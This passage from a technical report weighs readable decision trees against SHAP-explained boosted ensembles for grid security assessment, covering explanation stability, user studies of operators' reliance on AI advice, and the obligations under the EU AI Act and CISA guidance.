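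In one set of simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips among correlated inputs from 18.7% to 3.7%. The two measures of tumour size were harder to rank, and their order still differed between 25-model averages 30% of the time. The flips disappeared at 50 models, but only 50 had been trained, so that average included all of them. Caraker and colleagues' formula, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, gives about 120 as the number of models needed to settle this pair. With 25 models, $Z$ would typically be about 0.75, so the display would show a tie, which seems right for two inputs this similar.

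The extra training is practical. Arowolo and colleagues needed about two seconds to train each XGBoost model. At that rate, training 25 models for each of a thousand contingencies would take about 14 hours on one computer, or less on several.

A more serious problem is that the averaged SHAP values describe 25 models, but only one of them raised the operator's alarm. If that model relied on sensor A alone, equal averages for A and B would misrepresent why it raised the alarm. Engineers could avoid this by deploying the average of the 25 models. Because SHAP values add up across trees, the averaged values for an alarm would then be the exact SHAP values of the deployed model.

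Engineers can also reduce how much the model changes during retraining. On three sets of car insurance data, Côté and Côté found that measures such as keeping the training settings fixed made both XGBoost and EBMs considerably steadier, with a negligible effect on performance. Because an EBM is a sum of curves, they can measure the change directly by averaging the squared difference between each input's old and new curves over the data, then adding up these averages. An engineer can therefore see which curve moved before operators start using the new model.

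### Testing explanations against the model

A ranking that stays the same after retraining can still be wrong. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, check explanations without knowing the correct answer. They shift an input by a fixed amount and see whether the model reacts as the explanation would lead one to expect. They tested SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. The models came from a pool of 85, from which they kept those with an error within 15% of the best. That left 16 boosted models for California house prices and 27 forests and boosted models for wine quality. The table shows how often each expectation failed:

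| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top input moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top input react to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top inputs are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Inputs ranked as unimportant have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
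| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

SHAP ranked different inputs first for two models in only 10 to 12% of comparisons, so the top-ranked input was fairly stable on these data. When the top inputs did differ, the difference usually did not match a difference in the models' behaviour. LIME ranked the same input first for almost every model, but Spieker and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may mask real differences between the models.

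The last row matters most to an operator choosing a remedy, because it shows that an input with twice the attribution does not necessarily have twice the effect. For SHAP, inferring relative effects from attributions in this way failed in half of the house price cases and 70% of the wine cases. SHAP values do not measure the effect of a fixed shift, so these failures do not mean that the values were miscalculated. The tests covered only two datasets, with 50 predictions for each, and shifting one input by itself can create unrealistic cases.

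### Whether a tree is any better off

A single tree also selects between near-identical sensors, and does so more drastically than an ensemble. Once it has tested sensor A, sensor B adds almost no information and may not appear in the tree at all. Caraker and colleagues describe the same effect in the lasso, a linear method that keeps one input from each correlated group and drops the others, so the ratio of the kept input's importance to a dropped input's is infinite. After retraining, the tree may use B and drop A. A tree's importance ranking is therefore no more stable than an ensemble's, and probably less stable.

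An operator can read a tree without a ranking of its inputs. After every retraining, the decision path still shows how the current tree reached its prediction, and the absence of a sensor from the path does not imply that the sensor is unimportant. If retraining replaces sensor A with sensor B in a rule, an operator who knows that both measure the same thing will recognise the rule. This is harder with SHAP, which may divide the credit between A and B differently each time, so that a third input moves up or down the ranking for no physical reason.

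Retraining poses a greater risk to a single tree's predictions than to a boosted ensemble's. In an ensemble, the choice between correlated inputs changes the SHAP values but hardly affects the predictions, according to Caraker and colleagues. In a large single tree, a new root can change the predictions, which is worse than a changed explanation because operators could miss a danger. Before the new tree enters service, engineers can run it and the old tree on the same simulated states and examine every disagreement.

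Merging duplicate sensors into one input before training would help both kinds of model. Some correlated inputs, such as total demand and the load on a line, must stay separate because an operator needs to tell them apart. For an ensemble, engineers can report one total for a group of correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues recommend this because the total is steadier than its parts.

Single trees are unstable under retraining because many different trees are nearly equivalent, but this also gives engineers a choice. After retraining, an engineer could list these trees with a program such as RESPLIT and pick the one closest to the tree operators already know, and would know exactly how much training performance that choice gave up.

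## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can be accurate, stable and easy to read without changing what the operator does. It can also do harm by persuading the operator to accept wrong advice. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only through experiments with people, and they have run few realistic ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involved users, and about 5% involved real users doing their real tasks.

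### Two measures of reliance

Suppose an operator judges whether a grid state is secure, then sees the model's advice, and then makes a final decision. If the operator and the model disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the model is right, and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the operator is right:

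$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the advice}}{\text{all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person held firm}}{\text{all cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Suppose an operator is wrong and the advice is right in 20 cases, and the operator switches to the advice in 15 of them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is then 75%. In ten other cases the operator is right and the advice is wrong, and the operator keeps the original decision in four, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 40%. The advice leads the operator to correct 15 errors but abandon six correct judgements, so nine more decisions end up right overall.

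An operator who accepted all the advice without thinking would have gained 20 correct decisions and lost ten, a net gain of ten. That is slightly better than the actual result, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that people can tell good advice from bad. The net gain also ignores how serious each error is. If the six abandoned judgements were dangers that the operator had spotted and the model had missed, and the 15 corrections only removed false alarms, the advice did more harm than good. If a miss is as harmful as ten false alarms, as in the earlier example, the harm would equal 60 false alarms and the benefit 15.

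Both measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In a control room the alarm usually comes first, so engineers would have to collect these records in training sessions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, 20 of which asked participants to make decisions in stages. Interventions meant to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty studies used novices, and the tasks came mostly from education, business and leisure.

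### SHAP and false alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports an early test of whether SHAP helps people separate true alerts from false ones. The 159 participants were mostly students who knew some machine learning. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at ten people whom a random forest had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged whether the model was right, first from five inputs and the model's confidence, then again after seeing the SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, but the difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, SHAP made no significant difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

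The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, and used a model with 13 inputs that predicted school pupils' results in mathematics. Each participant saw some alerts with SHAP values and some without. The SHAP values again did not significantly improve accuracy, but they did affect what participants thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with two of the 20 who did not see them.

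This result is solid, but the task was narrow. Every case was an alert, so the experiments could not test whether SHAP helps people find dangers that a model has missed. Participants could also take in five or 13 inputs without help, whereas a grid operator facing 272 measurements may gain more from having a few pointed out. Weerts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Shapley-based explanations made people significantly better at predicting a model's output, which is a different skill from judging whether that output is correct.

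*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a later study of Shapley values, analysed 3,735 instances of people working with AI in high-stakes settings. The usual technical scores for explanations poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt in their decisions. Explanations could also raise people's confidence without making their decisions more accurate. That may be worse than having no effect, because a confident operator has less reason to run another simulation or ask a colleague.

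### Drone intrusion alerts

A more recent experiment did find a gain in accuracy, along with a loss of self-reliance. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost to detect cyberattacks on drones. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI evenly into three groups. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values computed by TreeSHAP, charts of each input's general effect, examples of changes that would alter the verdict, and a tool for testing changes. The third could question a language model that drew on the same information and answered in prose.

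All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the system was right about 14 of them. Nguyen and colleagues chose the alerts so that the system sometimes showed high confidence when it was wrong and low confidence when it was right. Participants therefore could not simply rely on its confidence, which had been a leading source of evidence for the students in 2019.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
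|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept the system's correct verdicts, but also more likely to give up their own correct judgements when the system was wrong. Participants who used the conversation gave up almost nine in ten such judgements. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose made the advice easier to accept without checking the evidence.

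A person who accepted all 20 verdicts would have been right 70% of the time, about as often as the two groups with explanations. Much of those groups' improvement in accuracy over the first group could therefore have come from overruling the system less often, which helps only when the system is usually right. In the earlier accuracy example, only 49% of the single tree's alarms were true, so operators who accepted every alarm because of an explanation would be wrong about half the time.

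Average trust was similar for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), but self-reliance was much lower with the conversation. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed most of this difference. The gap between the two interfaces is suggestive but not established, because each group had only 19 people, each person's self-reliance score (RSR) came from at most six alerts, and the statistical tests compared all three groups at once.

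Nguyen and colleagues recommend making it harder for operators to agree hastily when the model's confidence is low. For example, the interface could require the operator to compare the system's output with a particular trend before confirming a countermeasure. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to reconsider. Such checks take time, so a control room with a 15-minute cycle would have to reserve them for the most important alarms.

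### Copper and pulp operators

Evidence from working control-room operators is less precise but more relevant. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a forecasting display with 14 operators. Eight worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore, and six in pulp making for paper. The model was a transformer, a kind of neural network, rather than a tree ensemble, but its display ranked sensors by importance, much as a SHAP display would. For safety, the sessions took place on site in a separate room.

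The researchers covered the forecast with a sheet of paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Only four of 13 used the explanations. (The paper counts seven pulp and six copper operators for this test, which does not match the numbers recruited.) The others judged where the process was heading from the sensors they watch every day. All eight copper operators had trouble finding what they needed because the display lacked sensors they normally rely on.

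Interviews from the same sessions help to explain this. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that most of the operators did not understand the importance display at first glance. Most also believed that the model itself adjusted the important variables to improve the process, when it could only forecast. Other misunderstandings were more specific:

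- Operators with little knowledge of AI took an important sensor to be a cause of the forecast change. They were puzzled that the pulp's current Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in it, was important for forecasting Kappa.
- Copper operators did not see why the model used the day of the month, which is not part of the process they control.
- Some operators read the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as limits within which the process should stay. Even after an explanation, operators in general did not use the bands to judge the forecast.

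Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough. The most dangerous way to misread it is as a cause, since SHAP values do not show which action will clear an alarm. The display's one practical use was to guide operators to the high-importance sensors first. Neither paper measured whether operators ran the process better with the explanations.

### What operators ask for

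Operators already have their own ways of explaining a problem. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025), Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a value drifts, the operators plot related variables over up to the past eight hours to look for the cause. If they cannot find it, they search weeks, months or a year back for a similar situation and see what worked then.

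The researchers built a prototype that displayed five similar past situations in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32, next to a ranking of sensors by importance. Of the five operators who tried it, four said the two explanations together helped them understand the forecasts better than either did alone. For deciding what to adjust, three preferred the past cases alone and one preferred both. The operators also wanted to know when each past case had happened and what outside events had affected it.

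These answers show what people preferred, not how good their decisions were. They come from five people at one plant, and some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names. The past cases were also whole situations. They did not identify the smallest change that would have fixed the problem, which solvers can compute for a tree ensemble.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, which also produced these studies, adds that operators should be told how uncertain a forecast is, though some had difficulty reading an uncertainty band. It also points to a need for causal explanations, since operators think in causes while importance scores often reflect correlations. Operators told Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues that they wanted an easy way to give feedback and to learn how it affected the model. *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert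 Operators* (2025) reports that expert pulp operators were involved in every step of designing such feedback.

None of this clearly favours a tree or an ensemble. Engineers can add past cases to either model, for instance by showing earlier states that reached the same leaf of a tree. A tree's rules are no more causal than SHAP values, because the algorithm selects the tests that best separate the training states. A tree's advantage is that its rules contain explicit cut-offs, which an operator can compare directly with a plotted trend.

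### Noticing a readable model's mistakes

Experiments give little support for the expectation among supporters of single trees that operators will catch a tree's errors because they can see how it works. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews user studies in which explanations in the form of rules or examples often increased reliance on AI predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. Final decisions did not become more accurate. An operator who reads a tree's path could likewise be persuaded by it, even if a cut-off is in the wrong place.

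In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's internal workings helps people notice its errors. According to Weerts and colleagues, it made people worse at detecting mistakes on unusual cases. Kraft and colleagues, citing the 2021 version, connect the result with automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. Another possible reason is that studying the model leaves less attention for the case itself. Either effect would matter on a grid, because operators most need independent judgement in unusual states.

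The finding does not affect Rudin's point that people can see which facts a readable model leaves out, a benefit that needs its own test.

Other experiments measure whether people can follow a tree. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules by asking people to predict or verify a model's output. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, asked them which action the tree would output, and recorded correct answers, response times and ratings of trust. A tree is useful only if people can do such tasks well, but a person who follows a tree perfectly also reproduces all its errors.

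In one study in the 2025 review, larger explanations and repeated variables made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied, which is a reason to remove redundant tests from a tree's paths. In another, 25 participants understood an AI system better when it had fewer irrelevant inputs, its errors were less random and the boundary between its outputs was simpler. A small tree could do well on all three. Because its errors fall into particular leaves, engineers could print beside each rule how often it was right in simulation. An operator might then learn to follow a rule that was right in 99% of simulated states and to question one that was right in 70%.

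### Misplaced trust in sleep scoring

Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. A neural network suggested where the arousals were. In some sessions it gave only suggestions, and in others it also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that contributed most. The professionals used it either from the start or to review marks they had already made.

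Whether the reviews improved the marks depended on the standard of comparison. One standard was the set of marks in the original dataset, whose annotations had also trained the network. The other was a consensus built from those marks and the eight professionals' own unaided marks. The table gives F1 scores:

| Standard | Professionals alone | Professionals after AI review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
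| Marks of the kind that trained the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Measured against the consensus, the professionals found more true arousals after the review but also added more false ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on this standard, the professionals could not reliably tell the network's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The improvement in the first row shows that the AI moved them towards the style of its training data.

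Explanations strengthened that movement. During reviews, teams with explanations scored about 30% higher relative to the AI's own score than teams without them, again measured against the kind of marks used to train the AI. Their median review also took longer, at 66 minutes instead of 38. On a scale of 1 to 10, the professionals rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, their trust in the unexplained AI at 7.3 and their trust in the explained AI at 8.8. All eight called the explanations completely understandable. On average, they trusted the explained AI slightly more than themselves, although its F1 score against the consensus standard was no better than theirs.

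One participant said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. In the recordings used for the reviews, only 35% of its marks matched the consensus and 62% matched the original marks. Judged against the consensus, this participant's false marks rose from 156 to 236 after the AI reviews. In a later session without explanations, the participant checked only the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes. Kraft and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust. The shortcut worked only because the AI did well on that recording, and a lucky result like this could encourage an operator to keep taking it.

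The consensus is a weak standard because it covers only two recordings and the annotators agreed little more than chance would predict. But the difference between the two rows is a warning for grid engineers, who usually train a model on simulated outcomes. If they then judge operators by the same simulator, operators may seem to judge better whenever they move towards the model's advice, even when that advice reflects errors the model learned from the simulator. A more detailed simulation or records of real disturbances would give a fairer test.

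### From students and clinicians to operators

The students in the 2019 SHAP experiments knew what SHAP was and still did not benefit from its explanations. Operators could do better or worse. Many know less about machine learning, so they may misread an attribution, as the copper and pulp operators did. But they also know their process far better than students do, and may recognise an explanation that makes no physical sense.

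Clinicians resemble operators more closely because they are experts in their own field. Kraft and colleagues cite research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. This is consistent with the behavior of the nine operators who set the explanations aside and used their own methods. But experience does not protect everyone from over-reliance. The participant in the sleep study who trusted the AI too much had at least four years of professional experience, as did all the others.

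A grid operator may also have only minutes to decide, while sleep scorers can take an hour over one recording. Errors were common in the experiments, where six in 20 verdicts on the drone alerts were wrong, but the boosted ensemble in the earlier accuracy example missed only one dangerous state in 10,000. An operator would get little practice in overruling such a model on a missed danger unless trainers deliberately put wrong advice into exercises.

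The size of any effect measured on students or clinicians is therefore a poor guide to its size in a control room. Two qualitative findings are safer to apply there. Explanations can make people agree with a model more often even when it is wrong, and people's ratings of trust or clarity do not show whether this has happened.

### A tree against an explained ensemble

None of these experiments directly compares people who use a readable tree with people who use an explained ensemble. Nguyen and colleagues trained both a single tree and XGBoost on the drone data, where the tree was 77.5% accurate and XGBoost 81.1%, but they showed participants only XGBoost. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) used a decision tree, but explained it with SHAP and other added methods in both of the interfaces it compared. *ReShap* tested people on a tree but had no ensemble for comparison.

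In the accuracy example, the tree made 104 errors in 10,000 grid states and the ensemble made about 51. For the tree's readability to make up that difference, operators would have to correct about half of its errors without overruling any of its correct advice, even if nobody corrected the ensemble. Of the tree's errors, 99 were false alarms, which operators can examine one by one. The other five were missed dangers, and no alarm would prompt operators to examine them.

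Grid companies could make the comparison in their training simulators. They would assign operators at random to a tree with its paths or an ensemble with SHAP values, let each model make its own errors, and record every judgement before and after the advice. The number of useful cases each group needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

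where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' true RSR values. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If RSR is 40% with one model and 60% with the other, $n$ is about 94 cases in which the operator is right and the model wrong. With five such cases per operator, each group would need at least 19 operators, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Brorsson and colleagues had 14 operators in total.

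## What the law and regulators require

The main European and American rules leave operators free to choose between a readable tree and a boosted ensemble. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to limiting that choice, because it requires that people be able to understand and oversee any system it classes as high-risk. But those duties do not apply yet, it is unclear whether they will cover security assessment, and either kind of model could meet or fail them. The main American guidance on explainability in control systems is voluntary.

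### When a model is high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, is the fullest guide to these terms.

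Many process plants fall outside point 2. Copper flotation and pulp making are not on the list, and the draft also leaves out oil and hydrogen. A model in such a plant could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moves machinery to separate rules. The Commission must write these rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

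The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only assists users or improves performance in ways unrelated to safety does not qualify.

The Commission's draft is older than this definition and in some ways narrower. Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that merely inform people or improve efficiency. The user must also be a company or body that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive, so two grid companies could run the same model and only one would be subject to the high-risk rules.

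Neither condition depends on how the model works, so making a model readable does not take it out of the high-risk class. The July regulation also lists AI technologies for the bodies that certify products. A single tree and a boosted ensemble trained on grid measurements would both fall under the code for machine learning on structured data.

### Where security assessment falls

The draft gives examples for each sector, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats them online. These are the closest to the work of a grid control room:

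| Use on an electricity grid | High-risk? | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports decisions on critical functions |
| Warning the control centre of a likely outage, so that the operator can switch loads | No | One precaution among several |
| Detecting anomalies for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
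| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

A security assessment model fits both of the first two rows, because it supports decisions about grid stability and also warns the operator of danger in time for preventive action. The examples therefore do not settle how to classify it.

The Commission's reasoning for the second example is also incomplete. It points out that a wrong warning would not cause an outage, which is true of a false alarm, but a model can also miss a danger, and an operator who relies on it may then leave the grid in an insecure state. The third example is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the Commission writes that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so has no effect on its classification. If so, whether an operator checks the anomalies should not determine how the system is classified.

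The draft's more useful advice is to consider, when classifying a system, whether another system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A grid company that runs full simulations independently of the model has a fair argument that the model is not a safety component. The argument is much weaker, especially since July, for a company that has replaced those simulations with the model, because the model's failure could by itself endanger people. Such a company could still argue that a blackout is mainly a loss of service and not physical damage, but relying on this would be unwise because people depend on electricity for heating and medical equipment.

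A use on the Annex III list can be exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. Adding a human check does not by itself make a system exempt. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, has to document its assessment that the exemption applies beforehand and register the system.

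The Commission classes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. Systems used solely for cybersecurity are outside point 2, so a model that only detects attacks on a company's computer network would be too. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is also outside point 2, because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

None of these classifications is final. The general principles chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September the Commission's website still called the guidelines a draft. The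 final version will need to account for the new definition and could resolve the conflict between the examples.

### What operators must be able to do

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough that the deployer, the organisation using it, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. A grid company that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

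Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, who in a control room would usually be the operators. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
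- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 13 does not explicitly require that anyone be able to read the model. On one reading, an operator might interpret an alarm correctly by knowing that it means "a 9% probability that the grid would not survive this fault" and how often such estimates have been right. An unexplained ensemble could then comply if engineers had tested it thoroughly, as supporters of proofs and tests would want. On a stricter reading, interpreting an output includes knowing why the model produced it. The first reading fits the wording better, since the article requires enough transparency to use the output appropriately and does not set a fixed amount. The Court of Justice has not had to choose between the two readings because the duties do not apply yet.

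A single tree has an advantage under the stricter reading because its path shows how it reached the prediction. Operators using SHAP values would first need to learn that a feature's large share of the score does not identify a cause or an effective remedy.

A surrogate tree is the weakest of the three if the ensemble stays in service, because its path may not show how the ensemble reached its prediction. If the surrogate replaces the ensemble, it becomes the system that the law covers, and engineers can assess it like any other tree.

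Readability helps much less with the duty to make a model's limits clear. In the earlier accuracy example, only 49% of the single tree's alarms were true, and an operator could not learn this from its paths. The provider of either model would have to state how many dangers the model misses, how many false alarms it raises, and in which grid states engineers have tested it. A tree's provider could add an error rate for each leaf. For an ensemble with SHAP, the provider should name the value function in the instructions and warn that attributions may change after retraining. For a surrogate, the provider should state its fidelity on alarms separately from its overall fidelity.

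Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and neither a tree nor SHAP values can fulfil that duty. In the drone experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a display that helps an operator interpret the output could also weaken their independent judgement. The provider does not have to prove that overseers have overcome this tendency. A warning in the training course might therefore be enough to comply, although only a test with operators would show whether it worked.

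Overriding the output also depends mostly on things outside the model. An operator can always ignore an alarm or act without one, but doing so sensibly takes time and a second source of evidence, such as a simulation. If the control room has neither, the power to override is of little use, even when the model is a small tree.

Accuracy is a separate requirement from transparency. The July regulation lists both poor accuracy and a lack of transparency among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address. A company could not defend a tree that missed many dangers by saying that operators could read it.

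Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. If a grid company cut off a district to prevent a wider blackout, partly because of a model's output, the residents could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the model's role. For these systems, the Act's transparency requirements therefore mainly serve the companies and people who run them and the authorities that supervise them.

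### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

Systems already in service when the duties start to apply are also exempt until their design changes significantly. The provider can also keep supplying new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

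Grid engineers need to retrain models when the grid changes, but the July regulation does not define a significant change in design. Replacing a tree with an ensemble would probably count as one. It is less clear whether growing a new tree from the same inputs after a line enters service would count. A cautious company might delay a useful update to avoid losing the exemption, which would make the grid less safe.

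Delays in technical standards were one reason for postponing the duties. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows a published standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the legislators described the preparation of these standards as delayed and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. The Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Without a standard, each provider has to make its own case that a tree's path or a SHAP display is clear enough.

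All providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the staff's technical knowledge and the setting in which they use it. The July regulation softened this duty, so organisations do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Still, a company that gives operators SHAP values without teaching them what the numbers mean would struggle to show that it had complied.

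Companies can also set requirements by contract without waiting for the law. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a critical entity may demand a system that meets the high-risk requirements without revealing that it is a critical entity. A grid company could use the same contract to ask for error rates on dangerous states, which would help it regardless of the final guidelines.

### American guidance and nuclear plants

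In the United States, the most relevant guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines.

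CISA and its partners treat a lack of explainability as a practical problem because engineers who cannot understand how a model reached a decision find it harder to diagnose errors and audit the system, and take longer to recover from a failure. The agencies advise companies to explore, "where possible", interpretable models or tools that make decisions easier to understand. A single tree would follow this advice, as would an ensemble with SHAP values or a surrogate. However, the agencies call it an open question whether such explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology, so a company cannot assume from this guidance that a SHAP display is sufficient.

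Other parts of the guidance favour simplicity more directly. Companies should consider whether an established capability already meets their needs before turning to something newer and more complex. A grid company whose decision tree has worked for years would therefore have to justify replacing it with an ensemble, for example by showing that the ensemble misses fewer dangers on the company's own grid.

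Much of the agencies' remaining advice concerns performance and applies equally to a single tree and an ensemble. They advise companies to know in which states a model can fail and to compare its number of false alarms with its number of true ones. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. They also recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and training staff to check the output against other sensors.

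The agencies are much stricter about large language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions. A chatbot that only explains an ensemble's alarm does not formally make the decision. But the drone experiment suggests that a chatbot can weaken people's judgement, so a company that adds one to its alarms should check whether operators still decide for themselves.

The document imposes no requirements and describes every action in it as voluntary. NERC's standard on transmission operations is mandatory for American grid operators, but the relevant part covers the regular assessment itself, which ReliabilityFirst noted operators must still make when the software is down. A company therefore needs a procedure that works without its model, however readable the model is.

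Nuclear plants are also partly outside the European rules. The Commission's draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, such as a model that protects the reactor, from point 2 of Annex III, because nuclear treaties and legislation already cover the nuclear parts of a plant. AI safety components in the plant's electrical equipment could still be high-risk, so the AI Act might apply to a model that advises on the plant's connection to the grid.
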